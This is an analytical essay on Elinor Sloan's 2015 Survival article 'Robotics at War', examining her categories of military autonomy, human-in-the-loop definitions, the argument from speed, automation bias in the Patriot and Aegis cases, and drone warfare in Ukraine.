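# Elinor Sloan's "Robotics at War" (Survival, 2015) and its arguments

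## The article and its categories of military robot

"Robotics at War" is an article on unmanned weapons by the Canadian political scientist Elinor Sloan. It was published in the October–November 2015 issue of *Survival* (volume 57, number 5, pages 107–120), the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a research institute in London. The article discusses the move from drones that people fly and fire remotely to machines that do more of this work on their own. Sloan expects the move to continue, partly because combat may become too fast for remote operators, and tries to work out which of these machines Western armed forces should want.

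According to Carleton University's page *Sloan, Elinor*, Sloan was a logistics officer in the Canadian Armed Forces before completing a doctorate at Tufts University. Sloan also worked for six years as an analyst in Canada's Department of National Defence, mainly on US defence policy and advanced military technologies, and joined Carleton's political science department in 2002. Sloan's books before "Robotics at War" include *The Revolution in Military Affairs* (2002), on the idea that new technology can transform warfare, and *Modern Military Strategy* (2012).

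### The companion chapter

Sloan had made much the same case a few months earlier at the Kingston Conference on International Security, a yearly meeting of Canadian and American officers, officials and academics in Kingston, Ontario. The conference ran from 11 to 13 May 2015, and the organisers' record lists Sloan on the last panel, on policy recommendations (KCIS 2015). The US Army War College published the paper in May 2018 as "Robotics and Military Operations: Policy Implications for Civilian and Military Leadership", the opening chapter of Braun, von Hlatky and Nossal's *Robotics and Military Operations*.

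The chapter's 2018 date is misleading. The latest dated source in its notes is a newspaper story of 22 April 2015, so the text dates from that spring and does not cover the next three years. Most of the other notes cite military journals, Pentagon and Canadian Army documents, and press reports.

There is good reason to trust the chapter as a guide to the article's general argument, because the two texts date from the same year and share at least a central claim and an analogy. Carleton University (2015) announced the article with a quotation in which Sloan writes of the prospect that "lethal remote-controlled systems will become increasingly autonomous". The same sentence appears in the chapter with one hyphen fewer. Carleton's notice also paraphrases a comparison with the aeroplane, which armed forces absorbed into warfare in the twentieth century, and Sloan opens the chapter's discussion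 of the conduct of war with that comparison. This overlap is weaker evidence about exact definitions, because an author revising a paper for a journal can change a category by altering a word or two, so Sloan's definitions are safest to cite as the chapter's.

### The setting in 2015

Armed drones were no longer new when Sloan wrote. The United States had flown the Predator over the Balkans for surveillance in the mid-1990s, fitted it with precision missiles in early 2001, and first used it in combat in Afghanistan that autumn. The Reaper, a larger armed drone, followed. Critics asked whether it was just for operators to kill from thousands of miles away, but in Sloan's view the debate stayed fairly subdued as long as a human made each decision to fire. By 2015 the debate had moved on to weapons that could fire without a human decision. Government experts met at the United Nations in Geneva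 in 2014 and 2015 to discuss lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016), a position paper on military uses of autonomy, describes the talks as a debate over whether and how to ban or regulate such systems. In July 2015, between Sloan's conference paper and the article, researchers released an open letter against autonomous weapons at an artificial intelligence conference. Global Politics, a website run by academics and students, reported over three thousand signatories.

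### From remote control to self-deciding machines

Sloan starts from a definition in *Wired for War* (2009), a book by the American strategist Peter Singer. A machine is a robot if it has three things: sensors to monitor its environment, a processor or artificial intelligence to decide how to respond, and tools to carry out the response. Taken strictly, the definition fits remotely controlled drones rather poorly, since a human makes most of the decisions, but Sloan still counts them as robots. The definition is useful to Sloan mainly because it identifies the part that is changing, the decision about how to respond.

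The companion chapter classifies machines by how much of that decision they make. A remotely controlled system is "tethered" to a human operator by a communications link. A semi-autonomous system carries out preprogrammed actions without outside control. A fully autonomous system works out its own response to unforeseen situations. Sloan calls the last two "self-directed" and "self-deciding", terms she takes from the Pentagon's 2013 *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap*.

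Sloan's description of a fully autonomous machine contains several conditions, some much harder to meet than others. The machine would respond differently to what it senses in different circumstances, as a missile seeker already does when it ignores a decoy. It would look for the best solution in an unforeseen situation, and it would adapt and learn. It would also choose its own goal, so that its actions would "originate in it and reflect its ends", a phrase Sloan takes from a Canadian Army study. This last condition is close to what philosophers require of a free agent. Sloan does not say whether a machine must meet all the conditions, but she stresses the more demanding ones, describing a self-deciding robot as having neither a preprogrammed response nor even a preprogrammed goal.

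Sloan warns that the categories are "not set in stone" and treats them as a continuum from self-directed to self-deciding machines. That continuum leaves out remote control, although the article also describes a progression that begins there. The sensible reading is a single scale from remote control through semi-autonomy to full autonomy.

The Global Hawk, a surveillance drone, shows why a scale of autonomy works better than separate categories. An operator thousands of miles away normally controls it, but it can also patrol by itself within an area its operators have designated. Sloan's grades therefore describe how a machine is operated as much as the machine itself, since the same aircraft can be remotely controlled one day and semi-autonomous the next.

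Across this scale Sloan lays another distinction, between lethal and nonlethal robots.

| | Nonlethal | Lethal |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely controlled | Global Hawk in normal operation | Reaper |
| Semi-autonomous | Global Hawk patrolling a designated area by itself | Cruise missile |
| Fully autonomous | No example in the chapter | "Killer robots", which nobody had yet fielded |

This distinction is also blurred, because many platforms can carry both kinds of tool and their users decide which to enable for a given mission. Sloan keeps it because it helps in deciding where to put money and effort, and the chapter's policy advice depends on it.

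The table groups a cruise missile, which flies once and destroys itself, with drones that return. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, instead sorts autonomous weapons into munitions, platforms such as aircraft and ships, and operational systems that could plan a campaign. That scheme separates the missile from the drone, but it gives less detail than Sloan's about how much a human still does, which was what people mostly argued about in 2015.

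### Humans in, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually describe the human's role in relation to the OODA loop, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that a commander tries to complete faster than the enemy. In common usage, a human is *in* the loop if the weapon cannot attack until that person approves. A human *on* the loop supervises a weapon that can attack without approval, and can step in to stop it. When the human is *out* of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets unsupervised once activated.

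Sloan uses "in the loop" in the ordinary way, for a human who controls a robot remotely. She uses "on the loop" less conventionally, for humans who monitor several semi-autonomous machines at a time and delegate tasks to them, but she adds that the robots "would still need human permission to conduct a lethal strike".

Suppose that one operator is watching six armed drones and one of them finds a target, but the operator doesn't respond, perhaps because an enemy has jammed the link or another drone needs attention. The drone holds its fire under Sloan's definition of a human on the loop, but shoots under the common definition. When it comes to killing, then, Sloan's human on the loop is what most writers would call a human in the loop, because the drone flies and searches by itself but the operator decides whether it fires. This arrangement requires fewer operators but does much less to speed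 up the shot, which is awkward for an argument that rests partly on speed.

The chapter describes the remaining case, machines that "make their own attack decisions", but does not label it. A label was available at the Kingston conference. Bunker (2015), in a *Colloquium Brief* on the event, reports much debate over whether armed robots need a human in, on or outside the loop.

Sloan calls the cruise missile a semi-autonomous lethal robot because it conducts its own search, evaluation and "engage and kill decisions" within preprogrammed constraints. It strikes without requesting permission, yet a few pages later Sloan requires semi-autonomous machines to have permission to strike. The two accounts can be reconciled if we treat the launch as the human's permission. That reading is natural for a missile aimed at a particular building, but less so for one that searches an area and picks a target,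 because the person who launched it did not know what it would hit.

Sloan's middle category would have to include both precision-guided munitions and the Samsung sentry gun, although humans perform different functions in each. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) reports a classification that avoids this problem. It describes a weapon by which of four functions (trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility) a machine performs alone. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself, and sometimes navigates by itself, but a human does the targeting. The Samsung sentry gun finds targets by itself, using motion detectors, but its other functions are not autonomous.

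### The Pentagon's definitions

When Sloan wrote, the United States already had official definitions in the glossary of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The definitions are based on who selects the target. Once activated, a semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets or target groups that a human operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The Pentagon replaced the directive in January 2023, but Human Rights Watch (2023) found the definition of an autonomous weapon essentially unchanged.

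By this test, Sloan classes a cruise missile flying to a target that an officer chose as semi-autonomous. The Pentagon also classes "fire and forget" homing missiles as semi-autonomous, provided crews use them in a way that makes it likely the seeker will find only the intended targets. A missile that chose its own target would be autonomous, whatever constraints its programmers had set.

In the chapter, Sloan makes two claims about the directive that its text does not fully support. One is that human-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons are the same. Quoting the rule that commanders may use "human-supervised autonomous weapon systems" against targets other than people, Sloan adds in square brackets "i.e. semi-autonomous systems". But the directive's glossary defines a human-supervised weapon as a kind of *autonomous* weapon. It can select and engage targets with no further human input,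 while a person supervises it in the ordinary sense, with the power to intervene and end the engagement. The mistake probably follows from Sloan's use of "on the loop", which treats supervising a robot as giving it permission to strike. In that sense, supervised and semi-autonomous weapons would be much the same.

The quotation also omits the end of the directive's sentence, which limits these supervised weapons to local defence against sudden or massed attacks, either on manned installations or on board manned vehicles, ships and aircraft. This omission makes the permission look much wider than it was.

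The other claim, that the directive "does not address fully autonomous systems", is fair about the directive's wording but wrong about its coverage. The directive does not use the phrase "fully autonomous" or discuss machines that set their own goals. However, the Department of Defense allowed autonomous weapons to apply nonlethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic jamming, against equipment. For any autonomous weapon outside the listed uses, it required approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. These rules would apply to an armed robot that was self-deciding in Sloan's sense, because it would select and engage targets without an operator.

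Readers at the time noticed this. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) called the directive the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons. Gubrud, an opponent of such weapons, read the directive as presuming that the United States would develop and use them (*DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2012). Sloan was not alone in misreading it. In February 2021 a US Army colonel responsible for requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, said the officer was "simply wrong".

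### How the definition moves the date

How near fully autonomous weapons seem depends heavily on what the phrase means, and in 2015 there was no agreed definition. In February of that year, *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, still raised the question of how much machine intelligence "full autonomy" would need. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* defines an autonomous system about as broadly as possible, as one that performs some task or function on its own after activation, which would include much equipment already in service. Sloan's definition is close to the most demanding, and it has precedent. Firlej and Taeihagh note that some writers call rule-following machines "automated" and reserve "autonomous" for those that can teach themselves.

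The effect is visible among the speakers at Kingston whose papers Braun and colleagues collected. Tony Battista, a former Canadian defence attaché, calls a weapon fully autonomous if it can detect and attack targets without human intervention. He thinks such weapons are not far off, citing an estimate that a drone lacks only an algorithm for firing at targets it has recognised. Sloan, who requires a machine to have goals of its own, puts lethal versions "at least several years" away. Simon Monckton, a Canadian defence scientist, considers only weapons that are both tactically useful and legal, and expects none for the foreseeable future. The three disagree partly about engineering, but a good part of the difference comes from their having different machines in mind.

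A drone programmed to patrol a stretch of desert and fire at any tank it recognises would not be fully autonomous in Sloan's sense, because its goal is preprogrammed. Nor would it fit Sloan's account of a semi-autonomous robot with a human on the loop, because it fires without seeking a human's permission. The Pentagon would class it as an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval. Battista thought roughly this kind of weapon was close, and Sloan's estimate of several years does not apply to it.

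## Why Sloan expects weapons to become more autonomous

Armed forces first wanted unmanned machines for work that was dull, repetitive or dangerous, such as watching territory for days or clearing roadside bombs. Remote control was good enough for most of this work. In the companion chapter for Braun and colleagues, Sloan gives four reasons armed forces are likely to want more autonomy: communications links are vulnerable, remote control takes a lot of people, adversaries are working on the same technology, and war is getting faster.

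### Links, crews and rivals

A remotely controlled aircraft depends on bandwidth and, over long distances, on a satellite. If it loses the connection to its operator, it may be unable to complete its mission. The connection can drop by accident, or an enemy can disrupt it by jamming or a cyberattack. Sloan points out that adversaries were getting better at both, and that the United States remained vulnerable despite investing heavily in protected communications.

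Unmanned aircraft need many staff. Sloan cites US Air Force estimates that one Predator needs 168 people, one Reaper 180 and one Global Hawk 300 or more, and quotes an Air Force general who called staffing these aircraft the service's "number one manning problem". Autonomy would not remove all of those jobs, because an aircraft that flies itself still needs people to repair it and study its pictures. Thurnher (2012), in *No One at the Controls*, an article that Sloan draws on, counts technicians and intelligence analysts as well as pilots among the people a drone requires.

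Sloan's other staffing figure comes from the US Army, where some leaders thought a brigade combat team could shrink from 4,000 soldiers to 3,000 if trains of semi-autonomous vehicles replaced its supply convoys. That is a good reason to want self-driving trucks, but it has no bearing on whether a machine should decide to fire a weapon.

On rivalry, Sloan mentions that Russia, China and South Korea were all working on semi-autonomous platforms. Competition mainly makes the other three pressures harder to ignore. It does not favour autonomy by itself, since a state could also compete by building better jammers or larger fleets of remotely controlled drones.

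Sloan also describes pressures against autonomy. Some commanders want a permanent link to every weapon, and a robot that disengages if the link breaks, because they fear that a machine acting alone could give away an operation. Ground robots drive worse than people on snow-covered roads, when facing the sun, and in rain or dust storms. Autonomy is therefore likely to come later on land than in the air.

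### The argument from speed

As Sloan presents it, the staffing problem is a reason to move from remote control to semi-autonomy. It takes the argument from speed to get from there to machines that make their own attack decisions. In outline, the argument runs:

1. To win, a commander needs to complete the OODA loop faster than the enemy.
2. Future war may move too fast for remote operators to make attack decisions in time, and humans are likely to become the slowest part of the loop.
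3. A force without fully autonomous systems may then be unable to compete effectively with an enemy that has them.
4. Armed forces therefore have an incentive to develop machines that make their own attack decisions.

Sloan hedges the second and third steps with "may" and "likely", and she concludes only that states have incentives to build such machines, not that they inevitably will or that they should. The first step has no hedge and could use one, because a commander who decides quickly on bad information gains little, and the pace of a campaign also depends on how fast troops, fuel and ammunition can move.

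Sloan's note for this passage credits only Thurnher. In 2012 Thurnher, then a US Army lawyer teaching at the Naval War College, listed personnel, tempo and jamming as reasons for autonomy, and Sloan's sentence about a force that cannot compete closely follows Thurnher's. Thurnher ended the same passage with a line from Singer's *Wired for War*, that future weapons will be "too fast, too small, too numerous" for humans to direct. Singer had taken the line from Adams's *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001), published when the armed Predator had only just entered combat. Sloan also cites Adams, but for other points, such as the account of the cruise missile. Because these writers were partly repeating one another, their agreement is weaker support for the forecast than it seems. Neither Thurnher nor Sloan gives measurements of how quickly operators decide, or how quickly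 they would need to.

The claim also changed meaning between Thurnher and Sloan. Thurnher's fully autonomous weapon attacks without a human's approval, but Thurnher expects commanders to program it to engage only particular targets or types of target. Sloan uses the term for a weapon that doesn't even have a preprogrammed goal. The need for speed is a reason to build Thurnher's kind, because a gun that shoots down missiles has to react quickly, but that gun would gain nothing from being free to choose another purpose. So the argument from speed, if it works, supports building what the Pentagon calls autonomous weapons, but gives very little support for building robots that are self-deciding in Sloan's sense.

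The conclusion also doesn't follow from the second step, because people who are too slow to decide during an engagement may still be able to decide beforehand. In *Meaningful human command* (2023), Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients set out what treatment they would want if they could no longer choose. Commanders would study a fast weapon in simulations that slow its decisions to a human pace, then authorise certain actions in advance and accept responsibility for them. This would work only as far as the real battle resembled the simulations, and Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems will behave predictably enough.

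### A worked example

This example, with invented numbers, shows when speed rules out a human decision. An operator must approve each shot at an incoming weapon and needs ten seconds every time. The example leaves out the time the interceptor takes to reach its target.

| | Missile | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 850 m/s | 200 km/h (about 56 m/s) |
| Distance when first seen | 30 km | 10 km |
| Time until it arrives | About 35 seconds | About 180 seconds |
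| Decisions one operator can make | 3 | 18 |
| Operators needed for 40 attackers | 14 | 3 |

One operator can deal with a single drone or missile, but not with forty of either, because forty decisions take 400 seconds. The trouble with the drones is mostly their number, and three operators could just about cope if they divided the targets perfectly. Speed is much more of a problem with the missiles, because fourteen people would have to share out the targets and finish within 35 seconds, with no time for a second look.

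Under that kind of load, people may exercise little judgement even if a rule requires them to approve every shot. According to an essay in War Room (2026), a US Army War College publication, people in systems that run at machine speed will bundle decisions, defer too much to the AI's recommendations and change settings without permission.

Decades ago, armed forces began using defensive weapons that can fire automatically at fast incoming missiles. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx gun and the Aegis and Patriot defence systems among weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a human pulling the trigger for each shot. The crew decides only whether to switch on the automatic mode while an attack threatens. This is reasonable when anything approaching that fast is almost certainly a missile, but it is riskier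 against slow drones, which are easier to confuse with crewed aircraft.

Little of this applies to attacks on people. In the example, the operator has to act before the missile hits, but an operator watching a person from a drone usually has no deadline and can wait, look again or ask someone else. The result of waiting is more often a lost target than a sunk ship. The decision also takes longer, because the operator has to judge whether the person is a combatant and what the strike would do to anyone nearby. Time is short in some attacks on people too. Soldiers under fire need help quickly, and some defensive systems can already shoot back at the source of incoming fire, where there may well be people. But a machine that fires at once in such cases may kill people whom a slower operator would have spared.

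### The danger of machine-speed crises

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (*Survival*, 2017), Altmann and Sauer accept that speed creates pressure for autonomy but draw a very different lesson from it than Sloan does. They expect operational speed to "reign supreme" in future unmanned combat, and they worry that weapons fast enough to win a battle could also start one by mistake.

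In a political crisis, two states might station armed swarms close to each other. Each side's software would have to respond to signs of attack within a fraction of a second, because the enemy might destroy a swarm that waited. A malfunction, or a glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, could cause one swarm to fire and the other to fire back. The two sides could not have tested beforehand how their swarms would react to each other, since neither would let the other examine its software.

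Altmann and Sauer cite a harmless civilian parallel from 2011, when two Amazon sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other and raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million before one of the sellers stepped in. Built-in safeguards suspended trading during the American stock market plunge of May 2010, in which computerised trading played a large part, but two states in a crisis have no comparable authority above them to intervene.

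During the Cold War, both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack. People had between ten minutes and several hours to find out that the warnings were false, and that time was a safeguard. In the best-known case, from 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported an apparent American missile launch as a malfunction (Horowitz 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*). Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that autonomous weapons could take away time for the sustained thinking that helps countries back away from nuclear war.

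Altmann and Sauer also expect more deliberate attacks. Swarms that are cheap and hard to stop, and that put no soldiers at risk, would give an advantage to whichever side struck first.

The evidence for these dangers is mostly analogy. Automatic guns have protected warships for decades without starting a war, but they are built to shoot at whatever is approaching the ship. The runaway exchange that Altmann and Sauer describe requires autonomous weapons on both sides, as they acknowledge, and software authorised to strike back at the other side's forces. Even so, their objection reveals a gap in Sloan's argument, because she considers only how one force would fare against its enemy. Each state may do better by adopting autonomous weapons, whatever its rival does, but both may still end up worse off than if neither had adopted them, which is why Altmann and Sauer want a ban.

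Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019) attributes the effects of autonomous weapons on arms races, crises and wartime escalation to their greater speed and reduced human control. Horowitz's 2026 article treats the outcome as less certain than Altmann and Sauer do, at least for AI in nuclear forces. A state that is confident it could retaliate after a nuclear first strike has less reason to take dangerous risks with AI than an insecure state does. If that is right, the pressure Sloan describes will be strongest on the states that feel most vulnerable, which are also the most likely to misread a false alarm.

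### If a rival does not hold back

In the third step of her argument, Sloan replies that a state that holds back on autonomy may lose to one that does not. Altmann and Sauer report that Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, made this point in March 2016. He said that the United States would delegate authority to machines only where things happen faster than humans can react, as in cyber or electronic warfare, but that it might have to think again if it faced a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines". The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* likewise describes human review as potentially "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage".

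The reply is stronger because promises of restraint are hard to check. Altmann and Sauer concede that an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one can look identical from the outside, and that the owner could change the software within minutes of an inspection. A government that cannot tell whether its rival has kept a promise has good reason to prepare for the possibility that it hasn't.

The government can respond to a rival's autonomous weapons without copying them. If an enemy fields drones that hunt soldiers without human approval, the most direct response is a faster defence against drones, which does not have to attack anyone. The fear of falling behind is a good argument for automatic defences and research, but a weaker one for matching every autonomous weapon with one of the same kind.

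### What has driven autonomy in practice

One way to separate the pressures Sloan describes is by whether a perfect communications link would remove the need for autonomy. It would where autonomy makes up for a bad link, but not where a human would react too late even with a perfect one.

By this test, most of the new autonomy in Ukraine has been a response to lost communication links. Jammers cut the connection between a small attack drone and its pilot, often near the end of the flight, when the drone is low and close to the target's defences. A common remedy is software that steers the drone through the final approach after the pilot picks a target. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) report in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that Ukraine's former commander-in-chief considered the Russian Lancet, which tracks targets with an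 onboard computer, particularly hard to defend against.

By 2025 this kind of guidance was spreading quickly. In a CSIS study that March, Kateryna Bondar estimated that drones able to navigate by themselves hit their targets 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for drones that needed manual control and a stable link. In July the software company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits. These drones are semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition when the pilot picks the target, much like homing missiles.

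Both armies also get round jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Radio jammers cannot disrupt the cable, so the pilot keeps control until impact. The cable limits where the drone can go, and using it would make little sense if the pilots' reactions were the main problem, because a pilot still flies the drone.

Staffing has also played a part, though its effect is harder to isolate. After Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that 117 drones had taken part, with a corresponding number of operators. An army short of soldiers would like one person to handle several drones. The same problem arises in the United States, where the Pentagon's Replicator programme, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe it, aimed to deploy thousands or even tens of thousands of unmanned craft within 18 to 24 months, and it would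 be difficult to find a pilot for each.

Missile defence, which was automatic long before Sloan wrote, is still the best evidence that the need for speed makes weapons more autonomous. The evidence from other kinds of combat is thinner. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites Ukrainian commanders who have called for more autonomous operations to match the speed of modern combat. It also describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which an AI system consistently beat an experienced F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights with manoeuvres too fast for a human to counter. Air combat may well be the next area where human reactions are too slow, but a simulation leaves out much of the confusion of a real fight.

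A drone that loses contact with its pilot may need only enough autonomy to attack a target the pilot has already chosen. But if it loses contact before the pilot has found a target, it is wasted unless it can find one alone, so heavy jamming also gives armies a reason to automate the search. Israel's Harpy, which searches an area for radars without being given their exact locations before launch, could already do this when Sloan wrote. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite at least 14 newer models whose specifications suggest that they could autonomously target individual people, although governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used such modes in combat.

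## What greater autonomy means for command

As machines do more on their own, commanders make decisions earlier, and each decision covers more cases. An operator flying one drone decides about each target as it appears, while someone supervising six mainly decides which drone to send where. Anyone who launches a weapon with no communications link has to make every decision before launch.

American policy resisted this shift at first. In the companion chapter for Braun and colleagues, Sloan quotes a 1997 document in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the purpose of technology was "to equip the man". By 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had accepted machines that govern themselves "within programmed boundaries", provided that humans supervise them at some level.

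### Operating, monitoring and setting limits

Remote control lets a commander send a machine into places too dangerous for a person, while a human still decides whether to take each shot. But the commander needs a working link and a crew for every machine.

Sloan describes the next step as "monitoring rather than controlling" several machines at once. The same people can then cover more ground, but they know less about what each machine is doing. Because Sloan still requires human permission for every lethal strike, an operator may have to judge a target that one drone found while the operator was watching another.

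Sloan says less about setting limits in advance, although the constraints that people program into the cruise missile she describes are an example. Such a weapon keeps working under jamming and reacts at once, but the commander can't reconsider if, say, refugees start using the road after launch. Some limits are also much easier for a machine to follow than others. A weapon can stay inside a box on a map fairly reliably, but an order to spare trucks carrying civilians is only useful if the weapon can recognise them.

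### Reasons to keep the link

Sloan expects some commanders to insist on a permanent link to preserve secrecy. They may also doubt that a machine can do the job alone, since ground robots struggle on difficult terrain and in bad weather, and dust in Afghanistan caused failures even in early drones.

If a robot disengages whenever it loses its link to the operator, an enemy can stop it by jamming that link. *In the Loop?* (Singer, 2009) describes officers who dislike taking humans out of the loop but still want an exception for robots that have lost contact. Further exceptions follow, such as letting a robot return fire, and each makes the next easier to accept.

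A link also lets other people join the decision. Critics worried that remote control would make killing too easy, since the attacker's own forces are safe. Sloan replies that "warfare by committee" seems to lead to fewer strikes, because lawyers and officials watch the video feeds and veto any action they consider illegal. She calls the evidence anecdotal and gives no figures. Even with these vetoes, the critics could still be right if having drones available leads commanders to propose many more strikes. The committee needs live video and time to discuss it, so a weapon that searches and attacks without a link would remove this check.

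### When supervision is nominal

Sloan describes humans who delegate tasks to robots but must approve their strikes. Six years earlier, Singer had described a very similar arrangement, a US Army plan for two soldiers to supervise ten ground robots. But Singer saw a problem with the plan that Sloan's chapter leaves out. Researchers had found that giving an operator two drones instead of one reduced performance by an average of 50 per cent, and according to a NATO study, control of several vehicles by one person was "at best, very ambitious".

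Singer also argues that people who can overrule a machine often don't. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. According to Singer, the crews could only veto the computer's decisions, and were unwilling to do so because they considered its judgement quicker and better than their own.

Hawley (2017) gives a fuller account in *Patriot Wars*. A US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, he helped the Army investigate the shootdowns. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft were flying and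 mistakes were far more likely.

Patriot classified the first aircraft, a British Tornado, as a missile that homes in on radars. Commanders then tried to add a human check by leaving the system in automatic mode but keeping the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made them ready. When radar interference produced a false missile track, an officer ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, one of them fired, and its interceptor homed in on a US Navy F-18.

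Singer's explanation fits the Tornado better than the F-18. In the F-18 case, the commanders did not trust the machine completely and had arranged a second look, but the officer either did not know or did not remember that the order would cancel that second look. An Army board thought there had still been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommended reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

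Singer's other main example is less certain. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Singer writes that the ship's Aegis system displayed the airliner as a fighter and that the crew believed the display over other data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but that the crew, under extreme stress, reported it as military and descending. If CSET is right, the crew misread or ignored the system rather than deferring to it.

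People stop checking out of habit as well as for lack of time. The Military Times opinion article *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical radiation machine that often halted with poorly explained errors. Operators grew used to pressing a key to continue, and one of them gave a patient repeated overdoses. A drone operator who has approved a hundred correct targets could easily approve the next one without checking it.

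### Can training and design preserve control?

The Army and the Navy had similar technology but used it differently, which suggests that deference to automation is partly a matter of choice. CSET reports that Army guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and that training emphasised "rote drills". The Navy had several qualified sailors identify each contact, even when Aegis could do it alone. Aegis also let a crew automate some identification tasks and keep others manual, whereas Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing. The Navy's approach gave people more opportunities to catch an error, though the *Vincennes* disaster shows that it could fail too.

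Galdorisi (2016), in *Designing Autonomous Systems for Warfighters*, wants engineers to build in human control from the start. Before firing, the machine would show its operator a list of arguments for and against. This might slow down a careless decision, but the list would come from the same sensors and software that had identified the target. A Patriot system that mistook a Tornado jet for a missile would probably have displayed good reasons to fire. A more useful display would show the evidence for the classification and how it could be wrong.

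Hawley would teach crews that the system is fallible, train them on difficult cases, and test designs with experienced operators early enough to change the designs. After 2003 the Army added oversight and taught crews to question the system's output, but similar mistakes kept occurring in tests, especially when events did not go as planned. Hawley came to doubt that people can reliably watch a complex system through long periods of boredom and then intervene in a moment of panic.

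Limits set beforehand avoid that problem, since nobody has to stay alert for the right moment. Devitt's advance control directives, for example, have people make the judgements in advance, when they have time. But the F-18 case shows that a limit can easily fail if the person who lifts it misunderstands what will happen next.

Tighter control also has drawbacks. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often too little time to ask permission to intercept a ballistic missile. He still supports a high degree of automation against large missile attacks.

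### Tanks, motherships and swarms

Sloan thinks commanders will gain little from robots if they simply add them to existing methods. She gives the example of tanks early in the Second World War. Britain and France used them in ways that did not change the fundamentals of fighting, while Germany combined them with aircraft in a new and more powerful form of attack. Scharre (2015), in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, makes the same argument and adds that the German method also required new organisation, experiments and training. The comparison is persuasive because the Allies had at least as many tanks as Germany in 1940, so numbers alone do not explain their defeat.

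Most drone use before 2015 was conservative by Sloan's standard. Drones watched the enemy and supported ground troops, much as crewed aircraft already did, and they usually flew where the United States controlled the air. She saw two newer ideas emerging.

In the "mothership" concept, a force sends out a few valuable robots, each programmed to find and achieve an objective and then return to a central command post. In a swarm, many cheap robots search independently. When one locks onto an objective, it signals the others, which converge on the objective. The commander can accept losing many of them, and no single loss ends the mission. But one robot's mistake could bring the whole swarm to the wrong place, and the robots need to communicate with each other even if they no longer need an operator.

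Sloan argues that swarms would bring mass back to warfare. She describes a battlefield that has been emptying for two centuries, from the mass conscription of the Napoleonic wars, through the armies of the world wars, to the small, mobile units of recent decades. Her account works better as a history of troop density than of army size, which it gets wrong. Longer-range weapons forced soldiers to spread out, but the armies of the world wars were much larger than Napoleon's. Commanders can mass cheap robots where massing troops would be suicidal, because they can accept the losses.

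### What Ukraine has done

Mass has returned, but mostly without swarms. The Australian Army Research Centre estimates that Ukraine used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, up from about 10,000 a month in 2024. Russia sends hundreds of long-range attack drones at a time, but Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) notes that they generally follow assigned routes and do not redistribute targets after losses. Ukraine has systems that can coordinate this way, in groups of three, eight or as many as 25. Neither side had true swarms at scale by August 2026.

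Meanwhile, soldiers have continued to thin out. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a Ukrainian front line that machines increasingly hold. Sloan's reversal has therefore happened only for machines.

Many of these machines still have a pilot. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that drones trailing a fibre-optic cable now make up 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. When one operator handles several drones, the drones usually need attention at different times. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian bomber-drone unit, assigns each pilot up to five aircraft. Software plans the routes, which can take more than 25 minutes each way, and the pilot connects for a few minutes to line up each strike. If a strike takes five minutes, five drones need 25 minutes of the pilot's attention during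 a round trip of nearly an hour.

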